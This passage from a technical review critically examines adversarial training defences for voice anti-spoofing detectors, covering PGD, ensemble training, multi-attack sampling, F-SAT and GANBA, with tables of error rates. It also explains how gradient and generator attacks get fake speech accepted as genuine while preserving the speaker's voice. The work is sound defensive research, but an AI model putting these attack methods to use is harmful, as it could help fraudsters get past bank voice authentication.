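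Weak cues don't meet that condition, and an attacker can exploit many of them at once. If the second detector had 100 more measurements, each with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.1 in fakes, they would add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to a fake's score without an attack, making it much easier to catch. An attacker with the same budget of 0.25 per measurement could subtract 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5, leaving −1.5. Ordinary training gives these measurements weight because they reduce the loss on unaltered recordings. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, when these weights increase it, so the updates shrink them towards zero.

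Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their artificial data have one strong cue that matches the true label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. For example, 10,000 weak cues might each average 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each is almost useless alone, but together they identify the class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak cue by 0.08 reverses them all, and an ordinarily trained linear classifier then gets less than 1% right. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong cue, so it is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but is less accurate on unaltered data than the ordinary classifier.

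Whether the same choice arises for spoofing detectors depends on the traces synthesisers leave in fake speech. Adversarial training should steer the detector towards a single strong trace if there is one, but it may leave the detector with much less evidence to use if there are only faint traces spread over many frequencies.

### The first test on spoofing detectors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, applied this training to spoofing detectors. The same four authors had published the 2019 attacks. They used the logical access part of the 2019 data and two detectors that take log power spectra as input. One was a SENet, and the other was modelled on VGG, an image-recognition network built from a plain stack of convolution and pooling layers.

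Wu and colleagues first trained each detector normally. They then attacked it with PGD, using a budget of ε = 5 and ten steps of 0.5, and continued training on PGD examples newly computed for each batch. After this second phase, the SENet's accuracy under attack had risen from 48.32% to 92.40%, and the VGG-like detector's from 37.06% to 98.60%. Accuracy on unattacked speech hardly changed. They also tried smoothing filters on the input, with and without adversarial training.

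The gains are large, but accuracy is a poor measure here because the test data are unbalanced. Wu and colleagues tested on the development set, where about nine in ten recordings are fakes. A detector that labelled everything a spoof would be 89.7% accurate, only 2.7 percentage points below the SENet's result after adversarial training. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did fail in a similar way, giving the same answer for every image. The SENet can't have collapsed that completely, since it still classified ordinary speech correctly, but it might have been rejecting most genuine recordings under attack.

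The accuracies limit how common each of the two kinds of error can be. If Wu and colleagues attacked the whole development set, the SENet made about 1,890 errors after adversarial training. These could all be fakes it accepted, all be genuine recordings it rejected, or be any mix of the two. The table gives the resulting ranges in per cent.

| Detector under attack | Accuracy | Fakes accepted | Genuine recordings rejected |
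|---|---|---|---|
| SENet, before adversarial training | 48.32 | 46–58 | 0–100 |
| SENet, after | 92.40 | 0–8.5 | 0–74 |
| VGG-like, before | 37.06 | 59–70 | 0–100 |
| VGG-like, after | 98.60 | 0–1.6 | 0–14 |

Adversarial training therefore reduced the share of attacked fakes accepted as genuine, from at least 46% to at most 8.5% for the SENet and by even more for the VGG-like detector. The improvement is too big to be an artefact of the class balance, and accepting fakes is the error a bank worries about most. How the detectors treated attacked genuine speech matters less, since real attackers alter only fakes. *When Voices Deceive* (2025) tests detectors against FGSM, a form of PGD and other attacks, and avoids the ambiguity by using measures that show whether an attack gets fakes accepted or genuine speech rejected.

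### How hard the test was

The bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues used the same attack, with the same settings, for training and testing. Khan and colleagues list this as the study's limitation in their review. A detector can do well in such a test and still be vulnerable to other attacks, because training may have adapted it to the perturbations this attack produces.

Mądry and colleagues tested their models against stronger attacks than those used in training. Their digit classifier was 93.2% accurate against a single 40-step attack, the kind used in training, and 89.3% accurate against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their classifier of small photographs was 50.0% accurate against the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% accurate against 20 steps. They also tried a different attack objective, attacks transferred from other networks, and larger perturbation budgets than the one used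 in training. The digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed its training value. No equivalent tests exist for the two spoofing detectors.

The attack in the 2020 experiment also looks rather weak for a PGD attack. Its ten steps of 0.5 add up to exactly the budget of 5, so a spectrogram value reaches the edge of its budget only if all ten steps push it the same way. Mądry and colleagues used steps that add up to more than the budget, with seven steps of 2 within a budget of 8 for the photographs and forty steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 for the digits.

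The algorithm as printed can also stall. It keeps a step only if the step brings the recording closer to the wrong label, and otherwise returns to the previous point. There it computes the same gradient and rejects the same step again, so unless the network behaves randomly, the search makes no progress after the first failed step. A detector could therefore score well because the search stalled early, yet still be easy to fool with smaller steps or a random starting point. The experiment couldn't have detected this, so the results don't show whether it happened.

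The test data also made the task easier. Wu and colleagues say they tested on the development set to keep the training and test data similar, and that set contains the same six spoofing methods as the training set. Their results cover new speakers and recordings, but not new spoofing methods. Liu and colleagues had run their attacks on the evaluation set, where most of the methods are new, so the accuracies after training can't be compared with the EERs from 2019.

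Wu and colleagues also applied the perturbations to the spectra, and they describe no step that turned the results back into audio. The training may help against waveform attacks, which also change the spectrum, but the experiment doesn't test this. Newer studies often attack both. For example, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026) runs FGSM, PGD and two other gradient attacks on waveforms and on spectral magnitudes.

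### Discrepancies in the published method

Anyone repeating the experiment has to resolve several inconsistencies, the most conspicuous of which is a sign error. Wu and colleagues describe a targeted attack, which chooses a wrong label and moves the recording towards it. The attack should subtract the gradient to reduce the loss computed with the wrong label, but the printed formula adds it. The next line of the algorithm then rejects any step that increases this loss, so a program written exactly as printed would leave nearly every recording unchanged, and accuracy could not have fallen to 48% and 37%. The actual program must have subtracted the gradient. Liu and colleagues print almost the same formula with the true label, where the plus sign is correct, so the error probably arose in adapting that formula. With only two labels, the corrected targeted attack and Liu and colleagues' version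 take identical steps, because moving a recording towards "genuine" is the same as moving it away from "spoof".

The data used in the second training phase is less clear. The text recommends training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but the printed algorithm uses only clean examples in the first phase and only adversarial ones in the second. The two phases together could be called a mixture, but a detector trained for many epochs without unaltered speech may end up different from one trained on both in every batch. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs in either phase.

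The reported input settings are also inconsistent. The spectra have 600 frames spaced 0.001 seconds apart, which would cover less than a second of speech, whereas Liu and colleagues used a spacing of 0.0081 seconds and covered almost five seconds. The stated window length would give 863 frequencies per frame, but the table of the VGG-like network's layers shows 257. These are probably reporting errors, and they don't cast doubt on the direction of the result, but they make it hard to tell whether a replication that got different numbers had contradicted the original.

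For some years there were few other studies to compare it with. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification*, a 2023 review of defences by Wu, Kang and colleagues, listed no other study on adversarial training of spoofing detectors. Alavi's 2026 comparison, described above, gives reason for caution about training on gradient-based noise alone.

### Ensemble adversarial training

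Wu and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as their next step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had developed the method for images to fix a fault in training with single-step attacks. These attacks take little compute, but their strength depends on the model being trained. The model can reduce its loss by becoming harder to fool, or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each input that a single gradient points in a useless direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, the attacks used in training become weak while the model remains vulnerable.

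Tramèr and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large image classifier that others had trained against single-step attacks. It misclassified 26.6% of images when they computed a single-step attack on it directly, and 36.3% when they computed the attack on a different, undefended network and transferred it. A transfer attack uses less information about the model and should normally cause fewer errors, so this result suggested that the model's own gradients were misleading. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%.

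Their solution was to compute some of the training attacks on other models. The developer trains several networks in the ordinary way and then freezes them. For each batch, the training program picks either a frozen network or the model in training, computes perturbations on it, and uses them to alter half of the images. The model in training can't weaken attacks that come from a frozen network, so it has to learn to resist them. The frozen networks never change, so the developer can compute their gradients in advance.

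The table shows the percentage error rates of Inception v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column gives the highest error rate across several attacks computed on networks that were not used in training.

| Training | No attack | Single-step attack on the model itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
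| Ensemble, two frozen networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, three frozen networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Ensemble training gave the best protection against transfer attacks. Adding a third frozen network improved that protection very little and made the model much more vulnerable to attacks computed from its own gradients, because its training included fewer of them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from computing the training attacks on other networks, and much less from the variety of those attacks.

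The method doesn't stop a white-box attacker who takes many steps. Tramèr and colleagues report that the ensemble-trained models did about as badly against such attacks as the model trained on single steps. Mądry and colleagues write that PGD reliably fools networks trained this way. A bank may find this acceptable if its detector stays secret, because an outsider would then have to rely on a copy.

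Ensemble training is a less natural defence against the attacks that Wu and colleagues hoped it would help with, which are made from test data that differ from the training data, such as fakes from an unfamiliar synthesiser. It varies the network used to compute the perturbations, but not the underlying recordings. The theoretical result in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* likewise covers future attacks from other models, provided those attacks aren't much stronger on average than the ones used in training. A developer who wants protection against new synthesisers would also need to train on fakes from more synthesisers.

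The choice of frozen detectors probably matters more for speech than the image results suggest. Malafide's filters transferred badly from a wav2vec 2.0 detector to AASIST. If gradient-based perturbations transfer as badly, those computed on a frozen wav2vec 2.0 detector would mostly give AASIST easy training examples.

Haibin Wu's follow-up, *Defense for Black-box Attacks on Anti-spoofing Models by Self-Supervised Learning* (2020), instead put a self-supervised speech model called Mockingjay in front of the detector. A more recent system by Rafi, Hossen and Tohfa (2026) uses an ensemble in the more usual sense, averaging the predictions of three networks adversarially trained with PGD. An attacker then has to fool the average, but averaging at login doesn't by itself train any of the three networks on attacks generated with other models.

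## Mixing several attacks and choosing which frequencies to perturb

Wu and colleagues trained their detectors against a single attack. Some later researchers drew from several attacks during training, and others perturbed only the frequencies the detector relies on most.

### Why resistance to one attack may not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh (*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, 2019) proved that on some data no model can resist two particular attacks at once. They reused the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong cue and many weak ones. An attack that slightly changes every cue reverses the weak cues but not the strong one, so the model should rely on the strong cue to resist it.

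Now suppose the attacker can instead divide a total change of 2 among the cues however he likes. He uses it all on the strong cue, turning 1 into −1. But 10,000 weak cues that average 0.04 add up to about 400, and a change of 2 barely affects that sum, so the model should rely on the weak cues. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can get its average error across these two attacks below 50%, the same error it would get by always giving the same answer.

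Results on real data are less extreme. On handwritten digits and small photographs, their models trained on several attacks usually had 5–10% more error than models trained on each attack separately.

Speech detectors have a similar problem, though not on all data. Alavi's detector trained on additive noise was worse than the standard detector against filters on In-the-Wild recordings, but better on ASVspoof 5 recordings. There, its EER under a Malafide filter was 33.7%, compared with 47.4% for the standard detector. Under a non-linear filter, its EER was 50.0%, compared with 57.2%, but an EER of 50% is still no better than chance. These figures are averages over three runs.

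### Ways of mixing attacks

The most thorough approach is to compute every attack on every recording. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions of this. The first trains the model on all the results, which minimises its average error across attacks. The second trains it only on the most damaging result for each input, which minimises its error against an attacker who always picks the best attack available. The second version is closer to what a bank needs. In both, computing time grows with the number of attacks.

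Drawing one attack at random for each batch, or filling each batch with a mixture of attacked and unaltered recordings, takes less computation. The developer can also draw more often the attacks that still cause the detector to make errors.

Training on a mixture of attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to each of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that simple ways of combining attacks have difficulty finding the balance that minimises the worst-case error. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on three kinds of noise. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that didn't use gradients. They also found that combining noise with small rotations was more damaging than using either alone. A voice attacker could similarly add noise to filtered speech.

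### Kawa and colleagues' three attacks

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022, presented at Interspeech 2023), Kawa, Plata and Syga sampled attacks by difficulty. They pooled speech from the deepfake part of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, FakeAVCeleb and WaveFake, which gave them 41,217 genuine recordings and 702,269 fakes from more than 100 generation methods. They randomly picked 50,000 fakes for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. They also shortened long silences, which removes a shortcut that detectors are known to take. Each generation method contributed about 500 training fakes and 50 test fakes, so the test doesn't cover methods unseen in training.

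They attacked three detectors: an LCNN with 0.47 million parameters, the even smaller SpecRNet, and RawNet3, which has 15.5 million. All the attacks altered the audio itself:

- FGSM, the single-step attack, limits the change to each sample of the waveform.
- Their version of PGD takes ten steps and limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It can therefore concentrate the change where it does most damage.
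- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that carries the recording across the detector's decision boundary.

Each attack had three strengths. Ten volunteers rated attacked recordings, and Kawa and colleagues set the lowest strength at a level where the distortion was imperceptible. At the two higher strengths, the distortion was noticeable, but listeners could still understand the words and recognise the speaker.

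No attack was the most damaging for every detector. At the highest strength, PGD raised the LCNN's EER to 97.9%, while FAB raised it to 63.2%. FAB was more damaging to RawNet3, raising its EER to 85.5%, compared with 55.0% under PGD. Stronger attacks also weren't always more damaging. FGSM raised the LCNN's EER to 81.3% at the lowest strength but only 70.7% at the highest. These differences are a good practical reason to mix attacks.

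However, the mixture covers only a narrow range of attacks. A four-second recording has about 64,000 samples, so an FGSM perturbation at the smallest budget of 0.0005 has an L2 norm of 0.0005 × √64,000, or about 0.13, close to the smallest PGD budget of 0.1. At these budgets, both attacks add faint noise of about the same energy, computed from the same detector's gradients. FAB distorts the speech by a similar amount. The mixture contains no filters, codecs or pitch changes.

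### The sampling rule

Kawa and colleagues adversarially trained only the LCNN. They began with the normally trained model and fine-tuned it for ten epochs, because adversarial training from scratch had trouble converging. For each batch, the program either drew one of N attacks or left the recordings unaltered, with probabilities given by a list of weights. Unaltered speech has weight w_0 and the attacks have weights w_1 to w_N. After training on a batch with option i, the program updates the weights in three steps:

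1. It moves the weight of the option it just used towards the loss on that batch: w_i ← m · min(loss, c) + (1 − m) · w_i. The momentum m is 1/5, and the clip value c = 1 stops a very large loss from taking over.
2. It divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It averages each weight with a fixed target. The target is p = 1/3 for unaltered speech and (1 − p)/N for each attack.

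Suppose there are two attacks, and the weights for unaltered speech and each attack are all 1/3. The program draws the second attack, and the loss is 0.8. Step 1 raises that attack's weight to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.427. The weights now add up to 1.093, so step 2 rescales them to 0.305, 0.305 and 0.390. Averaging these with the targets, which are all 1/3, gives final weights of about 0.319 for unaltered speech, 0.319 for the first attack and 0.362 for the second.

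The third step keeps the weights close to their targets, so the rule is only mildly adaptive. If the program always drew the second attack and that attack's loss never fell below 1, its weight would level off at about 0.40. With three attacks, the same conditions would raise an attack's weight from 0.22 to about 0.31.

In an ablation, Kawa and colleagues removed parts of the rule and scored each version on how high and how even its accuracies were across attacked and unaltered speech. The version without momentum or fixed targets did worse than choosing at random. Because losses are high early in training, its weights quickly became lopsided and training concentrated on one or a few attacks. Restoring the momentum made the rule slightly better than random choice, and restoring the targets made it clearly the best.

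The largest improvement therefore came from the part of the rule that doesn't respond to difficulty. A fixed mixture with one-third unaltered speech might have done as well, but the ablation didn't test this. All the runs used the same random seed, so the small advantage of momentum over random choice could be due to chance.

Difficulty may also not be the right thing to measure, because a high loss can mean either that the detector needs more training on an attack or that the training isn't helping. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, instead favor attacks on which the loss is falling, and add a bonus or penalty based on how the losses on other attacks change. They compare losses on a logarithmic scale, so that an attack with naturally large losses doesn't dominate, and make sure that rarely used attacks are still sampled.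 They worked with 21 attacks on images. In a preliminary test, training on pixel noise helped against most distortions such as blur and fog, but training on most of those distortions weakened resistance to noise. If speech behaves the same way, a sampling rule needs to track these side effects, which Kawa and colleagues' rule does not do.

### Large white-box gains, small transfer gains

Kawa and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced LCNN's EER against attacks computed on the model itself from 78.7% to 12.5%, averaged over the three attacks and three strengths. PGD remained the most damaging attack, with an EER of 18.7% at the highest strength.

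They also tested transfer attacks, computed on SpecRNet or RawNet3 and used against the LCNN, and wrote that the average EER "also improved", to 11.3%. Their tables give an average of 12.8% before the training, so it improved by only 1.5 percentage points. The EER improved for nine of the 18 combinations of source model, attack and strength, and got worse for the rest. The next table shows average EERs in per cent.

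| Attack on the LCNN computed on | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The LCNN itself | 78.7 | 12.5 |
| SpecRNet | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| RawNet3 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| No attack | 2.3 | 8.8 |

The last row shows why the EER rose for RawNet3. Attacks computed on RawNet3 did little harm to the LCNN even before adversarial training. The LCNN's EER under FAB from RawNet3 was 2.28% at every strength, almost the same as without an attack. After adversarial training, the LCNN made more errors on unaltered speech, and those errors also raise its EER under attack. The increase in EER from the attack itself fell from 3.4 to 0.7 percentage points for RawNet3, and from 17.7 to 4.3 for SpecRNet.

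The training therefore made the LCNN less sensitive to transferred perturbations. But it also raised the error rate when there is no attack, and for a weak attack this increase outweighs the gain, leaving an operator with a higher total error rate. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attacker is to have the detector itself or a similar model.

Kawa and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from RawNet3 to its size, arguing that large and small networks learn different patterns. Another possible explanation is that the LCNN and SpecRNet share weaknesses because they use the same input features. The researchers ruled this out by computing the attacks with different features and getting similar results. But RawNet3 also differs from the other two in architecture and takes the raw waveform as input. Because the experiment included only one large model, it supports size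 no better than these other two explanations.

### F-SAT: perturbing only the high frequencies

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, adversarially trained RawNet3 on perturbed waveforms and found that this made the detector worse. They suspected that perturbing the whole signal destroyed too many of the cues that separate fake speech from real. Their alternative, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), perturbs only one frequency band.

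To choose which frequencies to perturb, Zhang and colleagues removed the low frequencies from recordings and raised the cutoff step by step. RawNet3 still recognised genuine speech until the cutoff reached about 4 kHz, and fake speech until about 6 kHz, so it relied mostly on high frequencies. Gradient attacks on those frequencies also did more damage than attacks on lower ones. Filtering out the high frequencies would remove the weakness, but Zhang and colleagues found that the low ones don't carry enough information to train a good detector, so the detector has to keep using the high frequencies and become harder to fool there.

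The F-SAT paper overstates its case in calling these high frequencies imperceptible to humans, since people hear well between 4 and 8 kHz, where much of the sound of an "s" lies. The more serious limitation for a bank is that a traditional telephone line carries almost nothing above 4 kHz, the band F-SAT protects. F-SAT can still matter for an app or a wideband call.

The premise may also be specific to RawNet3. *SONAR* (2025) fed two detectors built on a wav2vec 2.0 model only the sound above 4 kHz, then trained a simple classifier on their internal representations. Its EERs were 33% and 30%, so the detectors retained rather little of the useful information in the high band. F-SAT might therefore have less to fix in them.

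For each recording in a batch, F-SAT works as follows:

1. A short-time Fourier transform splits the recording into magnitudes (how strong each frequency is at each moment) and phases.
2. PGD looks for the change to the magnitudes that most increases the detector's loss. A mask D sets the change to zero outside 4–8 kHz.
3. The program combines the altered magnitudes with the original phases and turns the result back into a waveform. In symbols, the new spectrum is (magnitude + D · δ) · e^(j · phase).
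4. The detector trains on both versions of the recording, with a total loss of Loss(original) + γ · Loss(perturbed).

Zhang and colleagues used two PGD steps and γ = 0.1, which gave the perturbed recordings a tenth of the weight of the originals. Larger values of γ reduced accuracy without reliably improving resistance to attacks. Training took eight days on one type of graphics processor, compared with 4.5 days for ordinary adversarial training and two days without adversarial training. Perturbing the phases instead of the magnitudes made the detector much less accurate on unattacked speech, perhaps because it learned to recognise traces of the perturbation.

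### DeepFakeVox-HQ and the ablations

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, DeepFakeVox-HQ, because detectors trained on older collections did badly on recent fakes. It has about 1.3 million training recordings, roughly half of them genuine. The fakes come from seven recent speech synthesisers and two older collections. The test set has about 6,000 recordings, half of them genuine, and includes fakes from commercial synthesisers and social media. In the main experiments, the test fakes all came from seven sources absent from training, which made the test harder than Kawa and colleagues'.

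The following table gives accuracies in per cent under two-step PGD attacks. "Random effects" means that training also applied randomly chosen ordinary audio effects, such as noise and filtering. The frequency attack results are averages over four bands, from 0–8 kHz to 6–8 kHz.

| Training | Waveform attack: genuine | Waveform attack: fake | Frequency attack: genuine | Frequency attack: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
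| RawNet3 | 97.9 | 3.5 | 80.4 | 8.3 |
| With random effects | 74.7 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| With random effects and waveform adversarial training | 87.1 | 12.4 | 66.5 | 15.2 |
| With random effects and F-SAT | 90.2 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 91.5 |

F-SAT gave the best protection, but random effects alone raised the share of fakes caught under a waveform attack from 3.5% to 66.1%, possibly because plain RawNet3 classified almost any disturbed audio as genuine speech. When Zhang and colleagues computed the waveform attack on a different model, RawNet3 accepted every genuine recording but caught only 17.3% of the fakes. Training with random effects raised this to 91.7%, and adding F-SAT raised it to 96.4%. Random effects, which take little compute, therefore accounted for most of the improvement against an attacker with no similar model. In Alavi's experiments, by contrast, random filters hardly helped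 against a filter fitted to the detector itself.

The failure of waveform adversarial training is harder to explain. The detector caught only 12.4% of fakes under the type of attack it had trained on, whereas Kawa and colleagues' LCNN improved greatly with similar training. The training may have gone wrong because of poor settings or because RawNet3 responds differently to it. F-SAT's advantage over this version is therefore only weak evidence that perturbing waveforms is a bad idea in general.

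A comparison of frequency ranges isolates the effect of the band more cleanly. These accuracies are again in per cent.

| Band perturbed in training | Waveform attack: genuine | Waveform attack: fake | Frequency attack: genuine | Frequency attack: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 kHz | 97.8 | 79.5 | 97.0 | 75.1 |
| 2–8 kHz | 97.6 | 73.6 | 97.9 | 75.4 |
| 4–8 kHz | 90.2 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| 6–8 kHz | 91.2 | 85.0 | 92.3 | 89.6 |

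Narrowing the band from 0–8 to 4–8 kHz helped the detector catch more fakes but made it reject more genuine speech. Under the waveform attack, the average of the accuracies on fake and genuine speech hardly changed, from 88.7% to 89.1%. Much of the apparent gain in catching fakes under that attack could come from a shift in the scores, which would have the same effect as moving the threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't report the EERs that would settle this. Under the frequency attack, the average rose from 86.1% to 92.4%, so the narrower band really did improve the detector in that case.

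### The 29.3% gain

The abstract of *I Can Hear You* reports that robust training gave a 29.3% improvement over RawNet3 on corrupted and attacked samples. This figure matches the tables in the earlier preprint (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2024), whose accuracies differ somewhat from those in the conference version. In the preprint, average accuracy rose by 14.75 percentage points on recordings with ordinary corruptions and by 43.9 points on recordings under frequency attack, a mean gain of 29.3 points.

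The 29.3-point gain from "robust training" includes the gain from the random effects. Compared with a detector already trained with those effects, F-SAT added 2.2 points on corrupted speech and 30.4 on speech under frequency attack, or about 16 on average. The other 13 points came from the random effects. The 29.3-point figure excludes waveform attacks, on which F-SAT added 18.3 points.

These gains depend on weak test attacks. The frequency attack had a budget of 0.001, a fifth of the 0.005 used in training, and its two steps of 0.0004 can't use all of that budget if the search starts from the original recording. The waveform attack was also very quiet, at 58.4 decibels below the speech. In the appendix of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues kept the budgets but increased the number of steps to five, and got the following accuracies in per cent.

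| Five-step attack | Random effects only: genuine | Random effects only: fake | With F-SAT: genuine | With F-SAT: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 34.4 | 42.4 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| 0–8 kHz | 7.5 | 14.9 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| 2–8 kHz | 12.9 | 22.9 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| 4–8 kHz | 35.4 | 36.3 | 96.2 | 93.4 |

F-SAT still helped a great deal, and the detector was almost perfectly robust when the attacker stayed within the frequency band used in training. When the attacker could also change lower frequencies, the detector missed about three in ten fakes. Training on only one band therefore causes a milder form of the problem caused by training on only one attack.

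### Perturbing the top of Whisper's spectrogram

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, from October 2026, adapts F-SAT's idea to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper converts speech into a spectrogram with 80 bands, spaced to approximate human hearing. The method, called Mel-BAP, runs five PGD steps on the bands between 4 and 8 kHz and feeds the altered spectrogram directly into the network, which avoids rebuilding a waveform. The original and perturbed versions count equally in the loss. The perturbations increased training time by about 115%.

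Most of the paper's experiments measure generalisation to new synthesisers, languages and datasets. Its comparison of frequency bands, which favours 4–8 kHz, used only speech that had not been attacked. One table has a column headed "Attack", but it covers only background noise and changes of speed and volume, none of which were optimised against the detector.

The appendix does test adversarial robustness, on fakes from commercial synthesisers absent from training. It gives these EERs in per cent:

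| Test attack | Whisper detector without the new components | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PGD, ε = 0.002 | 11.42 | 3.81 |
| C&W | 15.85 | 5.24 |
| PGD on 0–4 kHz only, ε = 0.005 | 22.10 | 7.93 |

The full system resisted all three attacks much better, but it also has a second new component that compresses Whisper's features by different amounts for different recordings. The appendix has no results for Mel-BAP alone, so the improvement could come from either component or from both together. The PGD test budgets are also smaller than the 0.01 used in training, and the printed formula for the low-frequency attack alters the spectrogram, which a remote attacker can't access.

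The low-frequency test is a sensible check because it targets the half of the spectrum that training didn't perturb. But its budget is 2.5 times that of the ordinary PGD test, so the higher EER doesn't show whether the model is weaker in the lower half. An attack with the same budget over the whole spectrum could raise the EER at least as much, and the appendix doesn't include that attack.

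## Training against a network that generates attacks

PGD runs a new search for every recording in every batch. An attack generator replaces these searches with a neural network that learns to alter fakes in general. The network returns an altered version of a fake recording in a single pass, and the developer can use that version as training data.

### What a generator offers the defender

If G is the generator and φ its parameters, the developer holds the detector's parameters θ fixed and trains the generator to solve

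max_φ E_(x, y) [ Loss(θ, G_φ(x), y) ]

The min-max objective takes the maximum inside the average, so each recording has its own worst alteration. Here, one network generates the alterations for all recordings. Under the same perturbation budget, it can at best match a perfect search on each recording, so training against it gives a weaker guarantee.

Methods that search for an attack on each input are imperfect too, and a generator can come close to matching them. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a generator to attack image classifiers. It produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' published robust digit classifier to 88.93%, about the same as PGD with 100 steps and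 20 restarts (89.3%). Xiao and colleagues suggested that such generators could speed up adversarial training.

Their timings leave out the generator's training, which a defender has to include because the generator must adapt to a detector that changes after every batch. If one generator update per batch is enough, each batch needs about two gradient computations through the detector, one for each network, compared with about eleven for ten-step PGD.

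A generator can also learn to preserve the speaker's identity, which matters because an attacker has to pass speaker verification too. The developer adds a term to the generator's loss that penalizes changes to the voice. PGD can include the same penalty, but it needs a new optimization for each recording to balance fooling the anti-spoofing model against preserving the voice.

The gain in variety is less certain. A fixed generator usually alters a given recording the same way each time, and its changes to different recordings may be similar. A developer who wants variety needs several generators, or one that keeps changing during training.

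### The adversarial biometrics transformation network

Researchers at the University of Granada built an attack generator for voice login in Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), *Adversarial Transformation of Spoofing Attacks for Voice Biometrics*, which they had first presented at a conference in March 2021. Their adversarial biometrics transformation network is a small convolutional network that takes the spectrogram of a fake and returns an altered spectrogram. With full access to the target, it learns by minimising

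‖r(s) − s̃‖ + β · ‖v − ṽ‖

In the first term, s and s̃ are the detector's output probabilities for the original and altered fake, and r(s) is the attacker's target output. The program computes r(s) from s by replacing the probability of "genuine" with ten times the larger of the "genuine" and "fake" probabilities, then rescaling both to add up to 1. For any fake that the detector currently rejects, the target probability of "genuine" is therefore 10/11, or about 91%.

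In the second term, v and ṽ are the verifier's embeddings of the original and altered fakes, and β is a weight. This term keeps the altered fake close to the original, which may itself be a poor imitation of the customer. By contrast, the fakes that Kassis and Hengartner optimised against a verifier moved closer to the customer's voice.

Gomez-Alanis and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only whether the system accepts or rejects a recording. This attacker trains copies of both models on those answers, then trains the generator against the copies. The target detector was an LCNN, and its copy was a SENet. The test used the synthetic speech, converted speech and simulated replay attacks in the 2019 data. The table gives EERs in per cent.

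| Attack | Detector, synthesis and conversion | Verifier, synthesis and conversion | Detector, replay | Verifier, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 31.10 | 4.77 | 18.62 |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 7.02 | 31.46 | 44.42 | 18.83 |
| PGD, ε = 5 | 0.16 | 19.09 | 0.00 | 9.48 |
| Generator | 35.19 | 31.52 | 95.17 | 18.87 |

The generator degraded the detector far more than PGD did and left the verifier's error rate almost unchanged, as intended. PGD with the largest budget made the fakes easier for both models to catch.

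The comparison favours the generator because it has no perturbation budget, and Gomez-Alanis and colleagues don't report whether the altered speech stayed intelligible. They also don't describe converting the altered spectrograms back into audio. This omission matters most for replay, because a real attacker would have to play the altered recording through a loudspeaker, which would add new traces of the kind the generator had hidden. The 95.17% shows that the detector is fragile, but it doesn't measure how well replay would work at a real microphone.

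They had not yet trained a detector on these attacks. In their conclusion, they proposed as future work to "use the generated adversarial attacks for adversarial training" to make the whole voice system more robust. In November 2021, Gómez Alanís described this defence as ongoing work in his doctoral thesis, *Robust speaker verification systems based on deep neural networks*.

### GANBA: training the detector and the generator in turn

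The defence followed in January 2022. Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *GANBA*, kept the generator's design and its two-part loss but also trained the models under attack. GANBA stands for "generative adversarial network for biometric anti-spoofing", and the detector and verifier together play the part of the discriminator. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the detector and the verifier, and update the generator so that its altered fakes look genuine to the detector and keep their embeddings.
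2. Update the detector to classify genuine and spoofed speech correctly, and update the verifier on genuine speech only.

The generator's objective is the formula above. For the detector, Gomez-Alanis and colleagues specify ordinary cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and state that it should catch both original and altered fakes. Written out, that means minimising the average of

−log P(genuine | genuine recording) − log P(spoof | fake) − log P(spoof | G(fake))

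They passed only fakes through the generator, arguing that altered genuine speech would no longer be genuine.

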